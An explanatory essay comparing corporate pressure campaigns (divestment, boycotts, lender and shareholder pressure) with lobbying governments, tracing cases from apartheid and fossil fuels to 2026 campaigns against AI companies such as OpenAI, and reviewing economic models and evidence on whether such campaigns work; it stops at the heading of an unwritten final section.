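# Pressing companies instead of governments: from fossil fuel divestment to campaigns against AI companies

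## What corporate campaigns are and how climate activists came to them

A corporate campaign is an organised effort to change a company's behaviour by pressing the company, or the people and firms it depends on, without waiting for a law. Campaigners may ask a pension fund to sell its oil shares, ask a bank to refuse a loan for a coal mine, urge customers to cancel a subscription or persuade engineers to turn down a job. David Baron, an economist at Stanford's business school, calls such conflicts private politics, because activists and firms settle them without the state. Since about 2011 climate activists have put much of their effort into such campaigns, and in 2026 people worried about artificial intelligence are using the same methods on the companies that build it.

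### Shares, loans and insurance

A share is a small part of the ownership of a company. The company raises money by selling new shares, but it gets nothing when investors later trade them with each other. If a university sells its ExxonMobil shares, someone else buys them, and ExxonMobil has as much cash as before. The share price may fall if many owners sell and few investors want to buy, and a low price hurts a company that plans to issue more shares or pays its managers in them.

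Shares also carry votes, usually one each. At a company's annual meeting, shareholders elect the board of directors, question the managers and vote on proposals. An unhappy shareholder can therefore sell their shares, or keep them and argue for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. Divestment, a form of exit, means selling a company's shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, for reasons other than profit.

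A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. The company pays interest for a set number of years and then repays the sum. Banks also lend directly, sometimes through project finance, where the loan pays for one mine or pipeline and is repaid from that project's income. Large companies usually replace old loans with new ones, so a lender's refusal can reduce a company's cash, while a shareholder's sale does not. Insurers cover losses from fire, flood or accident in return for a yearly fee. Banks rarely lend against a power station without this cover, so a project can fail because no insurer will cover it, even when funding is otherwise available.

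A company's cost of capital is the return that investors and lenders demand before they fund it. Suppose a mine would earn 8 percent a year on what it costs to build. The company will build it if investors and lenders want 7 percent, but not if they want 9. Analysts measure such changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 7 to 9 percent is 200 basis points. Much of the argument over divestment is about how far, if at all, campaigners can raise a company's cost of capital.

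Much of the early climate campaigning targeted endowments, the pools of invested money that universities, churches and foundations keep for the long run, spending part of the earnings each year. Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts school in Pennsylvania, had an endowment of about a billion dollars, according to Fortune (2014), when its students began asking how the money was invested. College trustees come to campus, so students can reach them more easily than an oil company's directors.

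### Whom campaigners press

Corporate campaigns can be sorted by the people they press, because each group has a different kind of power over the company. Owners can vote their shares or sell them. Lenders can refuse loans, and insurers can refuse cover. Suppliers and customers can stop trading with the company. Workers can protest or quit, and potential recruits can decline to apply.

A secondary target is a bank, insurer, supplier or customer that campaigners press to reach another company. Secondary targets are attractive because they often have less to lose by giving in. A coal company that gives up coal has nothing left to sell, while a large bank may earn only a small share of its income from coal and care much more about its reputation with depositors.

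The movement against apartheid, the system of white minority rule in South Africa, pressed nearly all of these groups, and later campaigners took it as their model. *Squeezing Apartheid* (Davis, 1993), a first-hand account by Jennifer Davis, who had worked for sanctions since 1966, counts more than 30 American colleges and universities that by 1982 had pulled over $100 million out of banks and corporations operating in South Africa. Some churches kept their shares for a time and used them to put resolutions to the companies. Campaigners also pressed lenders, beginning with ten banks, led by Chase Manhattan, that had lent the country $40 million after police shot demonstrators at Sharpeville in 1960. Shoppers in several countries refused Outspan oranges, and American cities favored firms that stayed out of South Africa in their purchasing. At Polaroid, workers risked their jobs to stop the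 company supplying film for the government's identity cards. Pressure on insurers came later, with the campaigns against coal.

Anti-apartheid campaigners targeted companies and banks partly because governments had refused to impose economic sanctions on South Africa. The African National Congress called for a boycott in 1959, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed mandatory economic sanctions at the United Nations Security Council and conceded only an arms embargo, in 1977. Campaigners could still persuade city councils and pension boards to act. By the end of 1991, by Davis's count, 28 American states, 25 counties and 91 cities had taken some economic action against companies with investments in South Africa. General Electric dropped out of a $138 million mining venture in 1982 and admitted that public pressure in Connecticut, its home state, had played a part. Some 200 companies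 had ended their investments by the end of the decade, though many still did business in South Africa through licences and franchises.

The largest financial blow came in 1985, when Chase Manhattan said it would not renew its South African loans and other banks followed. It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. According to the book chapter *The Political Economy of Financial Sanctions*, strikes and protests inside the country and the state of emergency of July 1985 had already shaken investors' confidence, and banks worried about repayment had reason to leave without pressure from activists. Economists have also doubted the wider effect of divestment and sanctions. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found little discernible effect on share values, and Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa*, judged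 that sanctions probably had a very small role in ending apartheid.

But in 1986, twenty-seven years after the first call for a boycott, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment and new bank loans, and Davis credits the local campaigns with helping to bring it about.

### One bank, four years

In 2000 the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group in San Francisco, tried the approach on Citigroup, the world's largest project finance bank. Citigroup financed mines, logging operations and oil schemes, some of them in rainforests. *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (A)* (Baron and Yurday, 2004) describes the group's plan to change Citigroup first and eventually all lenders. Erick Brownstein, one of the group's campaigners, told The Dominion (2004), a Canadian paper, that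 Citigroup's weak spot was its wish to be the best-known consumer bank in the world. Students could also protest by cutting up their Citigroup credit cards, a tactic they couldn't use against a logging company.

According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of campaign histories at Swarthmore, the group wrote to Citigroup in April 2000, and a month later its campaigners addressed the board at the bank's annual shareholder meeting. Citigroup agreed to talks, which went on for two years without a decision. Meanwhile, the campaigners urged students to boycott the bank's cards and recruiting events, sang a carol called "Oil Wells" outside its headquarters at Christmas, and held a day of action in twelve countries. In part (B) of *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign* (2004), the campaign manager, Ilyse Hogue, recalls being convinced that no decision-maker at Citigroup was paying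 attention.

Hogue dates the turn in the campaign to the summer of 2002, when Citigroup was being criticized for its dealings with Enron, the energy trader that had collapsed amid accounting fraud, and over Jack Grubman, its star telecoms analyst. By the following spring, activists were canvassing the home town of the chief executive, Sandy Weill, according to part (C) of the study (2004). In April 2003 the group launched advertisements urging cardholders to destroy their cards, and a week later it declared a ceasefire in return for new commitments, as Lobe (2003) reported in *Citigroup Yields to Pressure from Environmentalists*. Democracy Now!'s *Rainforest Action Network Declares Victory* (2004) dates the end of the campaign to January 2004.

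Citigroup's policy covered its funding of projects that might affect sensitive ecosystems, indigenous areas and the climate. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, it went further than the Equator Principles, a set of lending standards that Citigroup and 17 other banks had signed the year before. The campaigners had no votes or subsidies to offer, so this was a lot to win in under four years. But in March 2011 they complained that Citigroup had raised $34 billion for the coal and oil industries in 2010 and had broken its promise. No law backed the policy, so their remedy was to campaign again.

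### Two defeats and a new target

In those years the big American environmental organisations were instead seeking a treaty and a federal law, and both efforts failed within eight months of each other. In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to decide what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which rich countries had agreed to limit their emissions. They left with a short accord that set no binding limits.

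The American bill took longer to fail. It would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the law sets a falling limit on emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit. A coalition of business leaders and environmental groups had worked out the terms in advance and, with Barack Obama newly in the White House, expected it to pass. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because no version could get close to the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. That November, voters elected a House far more hostile to any climate law.

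Many environmentalists blamed the climate bill's defeat in 2010 on the recession, or on Obama's decision to put health care first. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) found neither explanation adequate, pointing out that health reform got through the same Congress after just as many near-disasters. She argued that the climate coalition had bargained with insiders while its opponents organised voters, above all inside the Republican Party. She proposed a political remedy, a network of organisations across the country that could press politicians, so the defeat does not by itself make a case for turning to companies.

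Bill McKibben, a writer, had helped found the climate group 350.org. According to Sierra Club's *Divestment Goes Global*, he argued in a 2012 *Rolling Stone* article that the movement had relied too heavily on legislators who were themselves under the influence of coal, oil and gas companies. He called for a divestment campaign against the fossil fuel industry, like the one students had run over South Africa in the 1980s.

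Some students had already started. Accounts date the first campaign to between 2010 and 2012, and the *Divestment Timeline* gives the most exact dates. A student group at Swarthmore College, Swarthmore Mountain Justice, formed in October 2010, began its campaign the next spring and issued a call to action on 10 May 2011. Its members had travelled to West Virginia to see mountaintop removal, in which companies blast off a summit to mine the coal beneath. They asked the college to sell its holdings in the 16 largest fossil fuel companies (Raji 2014, in *Timeline*). They had South Africa in mind, according to the campaign's own site, Swat Divest (2018). The college did too, but it had drawn the opposite lesson. After selling its apartheid-linked shares, its board resolved in 1991 that financial return alone should guide the endowment, and it kept to that rule when the students asked it to divest.

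Only a handful of campuses had such groups when 350.org sent McKibben and others on a national speaking tour called Do the Math in November 2012. Students from Pitzer and Pomona colleges heard the talk in Los Angeles and founded a campaign that month. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Pitzer College Students Win Fossil Fuel Divestment 2012-2014* credits the tour with the movement's rapid growth. By October 2013, an Oxford University study had counted 41 institutions that had agreed to divest, as Common Dreams (2013) reported. Ten years later the number was above 1,500.

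Hardly any divestment campaigners claimed that selling shares would deprive oil companies of money. McKibben told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY, in *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born*, that it would begin "politically bankrupting" them, until politicians were as ashamed to take their donations as a tobacco company's. This is the stigma effect: harm to a company's standing with politicians, staff and partners, apart from any change in its share price. A Swarthmore campaigner writing for Common Dreams (2013) argued both that there was no time to wait for governments and that divestment was a way of pushing them. These arguments are in tension, because a bank's promise counts as success if the aim is to replace the law, but may count for little, or even get in the way, if the aim is to bring the law nearer.

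In November 2025, 350.org, the main organisation behind the drive, said it would cut about 30 percent of its staff. Writing on its behalf in *Time for Change*, Jellema (2025) said that local groups working at city and state level now had the best prospects in the United States. Colman (2025), in *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*, reported that 350.org would keep only three American posts.

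### The AI companies

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and programming assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They need enormous numbers of specialised chips, so they depend on investors for money and cloud companies for computing, and the same firms often provide both. Anthropic has had to publish the details of these arrangements because it listed its shares in New York on 19 November 2026. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of it and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and both also supply it, buy from it and compete with it. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest $15 billion in a deal that would commit Anthropic to buying some $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's computing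 commitments total about $895 billion, with some $70 billion due within a year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI company to trade publicly, though Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been publicly traded for years. OpenAI is still private, so it has no public shareholders to lobby.

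An activist with a grievance against one of these companies can press the same groups as the students at Swarthmore or the carol singers outside Citigroup could: its owners, lenders, insurers, suppliers, customers and workers. She could instead spend those months lobbying legislators. Does pressing companies achieve more than lobbying governments, and if so, when?

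## The case for pressing companies rather than governments

Campaigners who press companies have often just lost a vote. In 2002, after the US Senate declined to raise fuel economy standards for cars, Carl Pope of the Sierra Club said the group would go to the customers instead. Michael Brune of the Rainforest Action Network thought some companies listened to the public more than some legislatures did. Baron and Diermeier (2005) quote both men in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* to illustrate a shift from public politics, meaning work through legislatures, agencies and courts, to private politics.

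Campaigners argue, roughly, that companies have the money to block laws that would hurt them. But a company can change its own policy without legislation, and the new policy applies in every country where it does business. Campaigners can also reach the customers, lenders and staff a company needs. Once one company concedes, they argue, its competitors tend to follow.

There is plenty of evidence that companies block government action. *Invest Divest 2021* (2021), a report from the divestment movement, estimates that the five largest listed oil companies spent over $1 billion on lobbying and advertising against climate action in the three years after the Paris climate agreement. Sinha (2019), in *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms’ Stock Performance*, adds that a country's laws stop at its border, so a company can move its dirtiest work to a country with weaker rules. None of this proves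 that companies are easier to influence than governments, because an industry that can outspend campaigners when lobbying Congress can also outspend them in the newspapers.

Companies can act fast once they decide to. When the Rainforest Action Network asked the copy-shop chain Kinko's to stop buying products made from old-growth timber, Kinko's quickly agreed. But the network spent eight years campaigning against two Mitsubishi companies, although it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much. The group normally expected a campaign to take three to five years, longer than a session of Congress.

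The same timber campaign best supports the claim that concessions spread. The group started with Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain. Its rival Lowe's then gave in before the group had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, a timber company with no famous brand to protect, now faced losing part of its market and agreed to stop logging old growth forests. Baron and Diermeier argue that concessions can spread because a company that has accepted higher costs wants its competitors to bear them too. After Citigroup settled, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same.

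Some campaigners press companies in order to influence governments. Paul Gilding, a former head of Greenpeace, said in 2001 that lobbying governments took forever. He wanted drivers to press petrol stations, the stations to press the oil companies, and the oil companies to press governments. Bill McKibben's case for divestment also had a political goal.

### McKibben's arithmetic

McKibben explained the numbers behind his *Rolling Stone* article in a radio interview, Living on Earth's *Global Warming’s Terrifying New Math* (2012). Governments had agreed to keep global warming below two degrees Celsius, and for a reasonable chance of doing so, the world could emit only about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions were about 30 billion tonnes a year and growing by 3 percent annually, so he estimated that the world would reach that limit in 16 or 17 years. (Exact compounding gives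 about 15.) Fossil fuel companies, and countries that behave like them, already had enough coal, oil and gas on their books to release 2,795 billion tonnes. Four-fifths of that fuel would have to stay in the ground, and he put its market value at about $20 trillion.

The reserve figures came from financial analysts at the Carbon Tracker Initiative in Britain. McKibben concluded from them that a company whose value depends on fuel that nobody can safely burn has every reason to stop a climate law. He thought environmentalists had wasted years hoping that oil companies would become their allies. But he told the programme that divestment would not be enough by itself, and that if he had to bet, he would bet on losing.

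Nine years later, *Invest Divest 2021* claimed that the movement had succeeded in its core goal of helping to delegitimise fossil fuel companies as political players. It cited the 2020 presidential election, the first in which most candidates pledged to refuse donations tied to fossil fuels. The report shared the credit with the rest of the climate movement, and the pledges fell far short of legislation.

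McKibben's total also includes reserves that belong to states such as Kuwait and Venezuela, and colleges have no shares in those reserves to sell. Divestment by every university and pension fund in America would leave them untouched. This matters less if the aim is to free governments to act, because a law that cuts oil use also applies to oil from Kuwait.

### When a company gives in

Baron and Diermeier treat a campaign as an offer. The activists make a demand, promise a reward if the company meets it, and threaten harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad publicity, or protests that put off recruits. The company gives in if:

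profit after conceding + reward ≥ present profit − harm

A company concedes when the harm activists threaten and the reward they offer are together worth at least as much as the profit it would give up. If it doubts that the activists can fund their plans, it multiplies both by the chance that they can. Baron and Diermeier compare this to extortion, because the company ends up worse off than if the activists had never appeared, while Brune preferred to call it democracy in the marketplace.

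Suppose a high-street bank would lose $10 million in profit by giving up its coal loans. It thinks a campaign against it has a 40 percent chance of catching on, which would cost it $40 million as customers close accounts and graduates take jobs elsewhere. The expected loss from the campaign is therefore $16 million, more than the $10 million the bank would lose by giving in. The bank should give in even with no reward for doing so, and the activists could have asked for more.

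Now suppose that another bank serves only large companies and makes $60 million from coal. Few people have heard of it, so a campaign has a 10 percent chance of catching on and would then cost it $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million, so the bank refuses, and it would refuse even if the campaign were certain to catch on. Activists with money for one campaign will therefore choose the high-street bank, although the other makes six times as much from coal.

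Activists have to be choosy because campaigns are expensive. The Rainforest Action Network budgeted $1 million a year for each one, out of a total of $2 million to $2.5 million, and ran at most three at once. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activists' expected gain is:

*p* × (value of the change − cost of the reward) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of inflicting the harm)

Here *p* is the probability that the company is the type that gives in to pressure. Activists spend money and gain nothing when a company refuses on principle, so they prefer a company that may give in, and they also demand more from it. In the simplest version of the model, where each improvement is worth the same to the activists however badly the company behaves now, its current conduct does not affect the calculation.

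The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford as the American carmaker to target in its climate campaign, although General Motors had fought harder against climate measures. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors sold its cars under many names, and Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, was known as a supporter of the environment. Ford's own record was poor too, since its cars had the worst average fuel economy of the American makers.

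Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019), in *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, reach a similar result with two companies in different industries. Activists are likely to pick the company that has the weaker reputation or cares more about its reputation. This helps explain secondary targets such as Home Depot, which sold the timber but did not cut down the trees. Monroe Friedman's research on campaigns against animal testing, cited by Baron and Diermeier, is consistent with this result, as activists succeeded against cosmetics companies but failed against pharmaceutical companies.

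Other evidence fits less well, because it shows that campaigners do go after heavy polluters. Sinha cites a study by Hatte and Koenig, who found that campaigners disproportionately target industries that extract or use natural resources, such as oil and mining, and another by Lenox and Eesley, who found that larger and more polluting companies attract more aggressive campaigns.

### What protests do to share prices

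The case for pressing companies depends on campaigns being able to hurt them. Brayden King and Sarah Soule, who study organisations, tested this using 342 protests against listed American companies reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price movement from twenty days before the protest to five days after with the movement expected from its usual relation to the market. On average the shares did about 1 percent worse than expected. When King and Soule excluded protests that coincided with other company news, such as a takeover or an earnings report, the shortfall for the remaining 274 was 0.4 percent, which is on the edge of statistical significance.

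Protests about workers or consumers hurt stock prices most, and longer newspaper articles were associated with larger falls. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference. King, quoted in Ballantyne's *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, explains that investors react more to "perceptions or information" than to immediate financial damage. This fits the experience of the Rainforest Action Network, which avoided the word "boycott" because it found lost sales too hard to prove to a company. King later found that boycotted companies' stock prices fell nearly 1 percent for each day of national print coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

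These studies probably overstate the effect of protests, because they include only those that newspapers covered. King and Soule also didn't check whether the companies changed their policies afterwards. Sinha used a much larger and more recent sample, 7,729 campaign events against 405 American companies between 2010 and 2015, and found that share prices fell by an average of only 0.1 percent. The fall was 0.26 percent for environmental campaigns, and other campaigns had no significant effect. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.26 percent is $260 million, which is large compared with a campaign costing $1 million a year. But share prices often move further than that on an ordinary day, so a chief executive might not notice.

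### The argument for quitting ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman applied this reasoning to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He objected to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and to a $25 million donation by its president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. He also accused the company of putting more than $125 million into a fund that attacks politicians who try to regulate AI. If he was right about that, the company was helping to keep the legislature from acting, much as McKibben said oil companies did.

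Bregman thought a boycott could work because OpenAI was fragile. By his figures, its market share had fallen from 69 to 45 percent in a year, it was spending three dollars for every dollar it earned, and it would lose $14 billion in 2026. Investors were watching its subscriber numbers closely, and customers could switch in ten seconds to a product he considered as good or better. Baron and Diermeier had similarly argued that drivers can easily avoid one oil company but would find it very hard to give up petrol.

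VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) reports academic support from Frank van Harmelen, who studies AI at the university. He said that OpenAI cares about its image, just as Shell and the airline KLM do.

The direct loss of revenue would have been small. Bregman counted over 700,000 people in the boycott. If all of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year in revenue, or about 1 percent of the overall loss he expected it to make anyway. So his argument depends on investors taking the cancellations as a sign of worse to come. And since OpenAI is private, it has no daily share price that would reflect their alarm.

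Easy switching also has drawbacks. A customer who can leave in ten seconds can come back just as quickly, and those who leave will often go to another frontier AI company. That is fine for Bregman, who thought Anthropic significantly better than OpenAI, but it does little for someone who objects to the whole industry.

The organisers of QuitGPT, the boycott's website, wrote that they could push OpenAI "over the edge" and make other chief executives think twice before siding with Trump. This threat might frighten other companies, but it gives OpenAI little reason to change. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company concedes to avoid the harm, and a company that expects to be punished whatever it does has nothing to gain by conceding.

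Bregman's historical example was the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city. It lasted a year and made segregation a national issue. But the buses were integrated only after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the city's segregation law was unconstitutional.

### Cheap concessions

A company gives in when conceding costs less than fighting, so the promises activists win most easily are the ones that cost companies least. These promises may change very little, which is the main problem with the campaigners' argument.

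In 2001 Gilding cited BP and Shell as proof that oil companies could differ, since both had left an industry lobby that dismissed climate change, and BP was the world's biggest solar company. By 2012 McKibben was describing BP's green turn as a new logo and solar panels on a few petrol stations, followed by a return to its core business. Ford promised to improve the fuel economy of its sport utility vehicles (SUVs) by 25 percent by 2005, but dropped the promise when demand for large SUVs surged.

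Concessions may also get weaker as more companies make them. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, a company that acts before activists target it can satisfy them with less than half the change a campaign would demand, provided they keep their promise to leave it alone. The Rainforest Action Network tried to counter this by asking each new target to do more than the last.

Leakage can also weaken a campaign. It happens when the restricted activity moves to a firm, lender or place that the restriction does not cover. If the high-street bank in the example gives up coal, its borrowers may go to the other bank. In that case, the campaign will have cost the high-street bank $10 million and the mines almost nothing.

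Campaigners can fairly reply that a promise may cost the company making it little but its supplier a lot. Home Depot could sell other timber, but Boise Cascade could not easily replace Home Depot, Lowe's and Kinko's all at once. The effect of such a promise therefore depends on how many other buyers, lenders or insurers will still do business with the supplier.

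## The case for keeping the shares and voting them

When an investor sells her oil shares, someone else usually takes her place, as happens when a bank gives up coal. Many economists therefore advise concerned owners to keep their shares and vote them. Such owners often object to only one thing a company does. Trinity Church, for example, tried to stop Walmart selling magazines for automatic weapons but had nothing against Walmart itself.

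Broccardo, Hart and Zingales turned this advice into a mathematical model in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). They found that voting can achieve a lot even if most shareholders care very little about other people, while selling achieves little unless shareholders care a great deal.

### What a vote costs the voter

In the model, a company can either keep polluting or pay to stop. The pollution harms people all over the world, so each investor's own part of the harm is too small to notice, and a purely selfish investor would never pay to prevent it. Some investors in the model, however, give a little weight to other people's welfare. An investor with a weight of 0.01 would give up a dollar if it made other people at least 100 dollars better off.

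Suppose a chemical company has 100 million shares worth $20 each. For $20 million, or 20 cents a share, it could stop polluting a river and prevent $100 million of harm. An investor who owns 100 shares votes for the clean-up if:

weight × (harm prevented − cost to the other shareholders) > cost to her

The clean-up would cost her $20. It would make other people about $80 million better off, since they would avoid $100 million of harm and the other shareholders would pay nearly all of the $20 million. If she gives other people's gains a weight of 0.001, she values that $80 million at $80,000, so she votes yes. She would vote yes with any weight above 0.00000025.

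Her vote will almost certainly not decide the result, but the paper assumes that she votes as if it would, because her choice matters only in that case. If the clean-up wins, the shareholders who voted against it also pay their 20 cents a share, just as taxpayers pay for a flood barrier they opposed. So no shareholder can leave the cost to the others, as people often do with voluntary good works.

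Large shareholders have more reason to vote against reducing harm at the company's expense. In 1984 DuPont could have paid $19 million to burn a toxic chemical, PFOA, but it released the chemical into the Ohio River, doing harm later valued at $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. By Broccardo and colleagues' arithmetic, the family would have favored burning the chemical only if it valued preventing a dollar of harm to others at more than about one cent of its own money. Burning it would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. Economists usually welcome large shareholders because they monitor managers, but here a large shareholder bears more of the cost of reducing harm.

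The investor in the example would also vote against a wasteful clean-up. If the pollution did only $10 million of harm, spending $20 million to stop it would leave other people worse off overall. But if she cared only about the river and not about her fellow shareholders' money, she would vote yes and the company would spend too much.

She might also hesitate to vote yes if she had to vote on many companies at once. With 100 shares in each of a thousand such companies, she would lose $20,000. The benefit to others would also be a thousand times larger, so in the model she still votes yes. In practice, someone willing to give up $20 may refuse to give up $20,000, and the authors accept that such investors could vote for less than society needs.

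### What selling achieves

Now suppose every company faces the same choice, and some investors announce they will hold shares only in companies that have cleaned up. Managers who want a high share price then have a reason to clean up. But polluting companies still earn 20 cents a share more than clean ones, so investors who don't care about the river buy more of their shares as soon as the price drops. If a tenth of investors sell, the price of a $20 share falls by only 2 cents.

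The fraction of companies that clean up is:

*s* × [1 − (1 − *s*) × *c* ÷ *r*]

Here *s* is the fraction of investors who sell, *c* is the clean-up cost per share, and *r* is the extra return per share that investors expected, before anyone sold, as a reward for risk. If *r* is 50 cents and a tenth of investors sell, 6.4 percent of companies clean up. If half sell, 40 percent clean up. If *r* is only 15 cents, other investors are so easily persuaded to buy the unwanted shares that no company cleans up until a quarter of investors have sold. Selling the shares of a single polluter and buying those of other polluters has no effect, because the sellers and the other investors swap holdings.

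The investor with a weight of 0.001 would not sell. If *r* is 50 cents, she would want only 60 clean shares in place of 100 polluting ones, because clean shares pay less for the same risk. Her switch would clean up about 60 shares' worth of business and prevent $60 of harm, which she values at 6 cents. After allowing for risk, it would cost her about $16. The first person to sell would need a weight of about 0.27, roughly a million times the weight needed to vote yes. The weight needed to sell falls as other investors sell, but only to about 0.17. It is so much higher than the weight needed to vote yes because a seller pays for the clean-up out of her own returns, while a successful vote makes every shareholder pay.

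Few people seem to care enough about strangers to sell their shares in a polluting company. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales 2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, finds that if investors value other people's welfare about as much as people do in experiments, nobody sells unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

Boycotts work much like divestment, since other shoppers buy what the boycotters leave on the shelf. But campaigners may do better with shoppers than with investors if investors are easier to replace. Refusing to work for a company may be more effective still, because highly qualified workers are hard to replace.

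### Who gets to vote

Mutual funds and pension funds hold most shares, so the investor in the example may not have a vote, because her fund manager votes for her. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, has required managers to vote in their clients' best interests. If "best interests" means only financial interests, a manager can't vote to spend 20 cents a share on a river, even if every client wants to.

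Fund managers could ask their clients how to vote, or hand the votes over to them, as the asset manager BlackRock had started to do by 2022. They could also advertise how they will vote so that investors can choose a fund on that basis. Engine No. 1, the firm that got directors elected at ExxonMobil in 2021, launched a fund that did this. Moving money to such a fund is also a kind of exit, but it gives the votes to a manager who agrees with the investor, while selling a share gives the vote to whoever buys it.

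The model also assumes that the vote binds the company, but most shareholder resolutions are only advisory. Broccardo and colleagues report that the share of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in the first half of 2021. They cite a study by Naaraayanan and colleagues, which found that companies targeted with environmental proposals cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. Some of these companies may have been about to change anyway.

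A company may take its shareholders' advice seriously if they can also vote out its directors. In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) studied the holdings and votes of American mutual funds and found that voice, or using shares to influence a company, generally works, particularly when directors are up for re-election.

At some companies, ordinary shareholders can't win any vote. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, and Koch Industries is privately held. Founders who expect opposition from shareholders can give themselves extra votes before they sell any shares.

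A takeover could undo a successful vote. In the example, the clean-up lowers the share price from $20 to $19.80. A bidder who plans to resume polluting could offer $19.90 and announce that, once he has a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $19.85. Refusing would not help a small shareholder, because she can't stop him alone. He would gain at least 10 cents a share, or $10 million. Recent court decisions and the takeover defences of American companies have made such bids harder.

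Owners can also use their votes to demand more pollution. A hedge fund, for example, can buy oil shares to press for more drilling. Whenever a concerned owner sells to a fund like that, the owners who want more drilling get closer to a majority, which is a good reason to keep the shares. But if most shareholders care only about profit, the concerned owners lose every vote. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that selling then generally works better than voting, though neither does enough. So their case for keeping the shares depends on how many other shareholders care at least a little about pollution.

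The paper compares shareholder votes to referendums on a single issue. Companies can spend heavily to win a referendum, as Uber and Lyft did in California, while shareholders can limit what their own company spends on politics. Shareholder votes can also deal with companies one at a time, while a law has to be general. But votes depend on wealth. Someone with $5 million in shares has a hundred times the votes of someone with $50,000, and the people who live by the river may have none.

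### Selling in public

The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents oil and gas producers, also advises investors to engage with companies rather than sell. *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023) takes this as a sign that the industry prefers engagement. The paper argues that a public pledge to sell is a way of speaking up, and that people take it more seriously than words because the investor acts on it.

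The usual model has responsible investors who sell and indifferent investors who buy. Becht and colleagues add a third, larger group, who own many shares and pay attention to what well-known institutions do. When the Vatican or Harvard pledges to sell, the shares it sells hardly matter. But investors in the third group may conclude that climate laws are becoming more likely, or come to share the moral objection, and sell much larger holdings.

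Their main example is Ireland, where parliament voted in January 2017 to make the state investment fund sell its fossil fuel shares and passed the final act in July 2018. The fund held €72 million of these shares, including €1.5 million of ExxonMobil, a company worth $354 billion. But in the seven days around each vote, shares in the 40 American companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves did worse than expected. The shortfall was 3.4 percent, or $31 billion, around the first vote and 4.1 percent, or $21 billion, around the second. The fund held shares in only 16 of the 40 companies and did not start selling until December 2018.

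The fund's own sales can't have caused such large losses, but the votes may not have caused them either. Becht and colleagues calculated the expected share prices using a world share index but not the price of oil, so a fall in the oil price that week would look the same as an effect of the votes.

They also studied the 25 days between 2014 and 2021 when tweets about divestment spread most widely after a recent pledge. Over three days, the American companies on the movement's target list did 0.9 percent worse than expected, a total loss of $87 billion. Other heavy emitters, such as airlines and cement makers, did 0.2 percent worse, although the campaigners had not asked anyone to sell their shares. Companies with top marks for their climate policies showed no clear change. They take the losses at the other heavy emitters as evidence that the pledges changed what investors expected of governments.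 But among American companies, those losses did not last a month, unlike the losses at companies on the target list.

An investor that pledges to sell its shares can still talk to the company. The Irish fund had hired Hermes EOS, a firm that speaks to companies on behalf of many investors, and the firm went on doing so. Becht (2025), in a talk also called *Voice Through Divestment*, called the choice between exit and voice a "false dichotomy". He thinks selling quietly is much less effective than selling publicly. He also argues that laws punishing institutions for divesting suggest that people think it works, though politicians also punish gestures they merely dislike.

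Broccardo and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that newspapers cover a shareholder vote at most twice but report each time another famous institution sells, so selling is better at changing people's minds. But they see no guarantee that the campaigns that attract the most attention have the best causes. At the conference where Becht spoke, Ormazabal (2025) cited a 2020 review that had found no evidence of a stigma effect. He said the new study filled that gap, but asked whether such effects depend on the political mood.

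If Becht and colleagues are right, investors probably treat divestment pledges as a sign that climate laws are coming. Two years after ordering its fund to sell, Ireland passed a law committing it to net zero emissions by 2050, and Becht and colleagues suggest that investors had expected something like it. They also found that pledges in the United States usually came before net zero commitments, but they don't claim that the pledges caused the commitments. In Australia, pledges did not lower share prices, and they suggest this was because investors expected the fossil fuel lobby to go on blocking climate laws.

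## The case for putting law first

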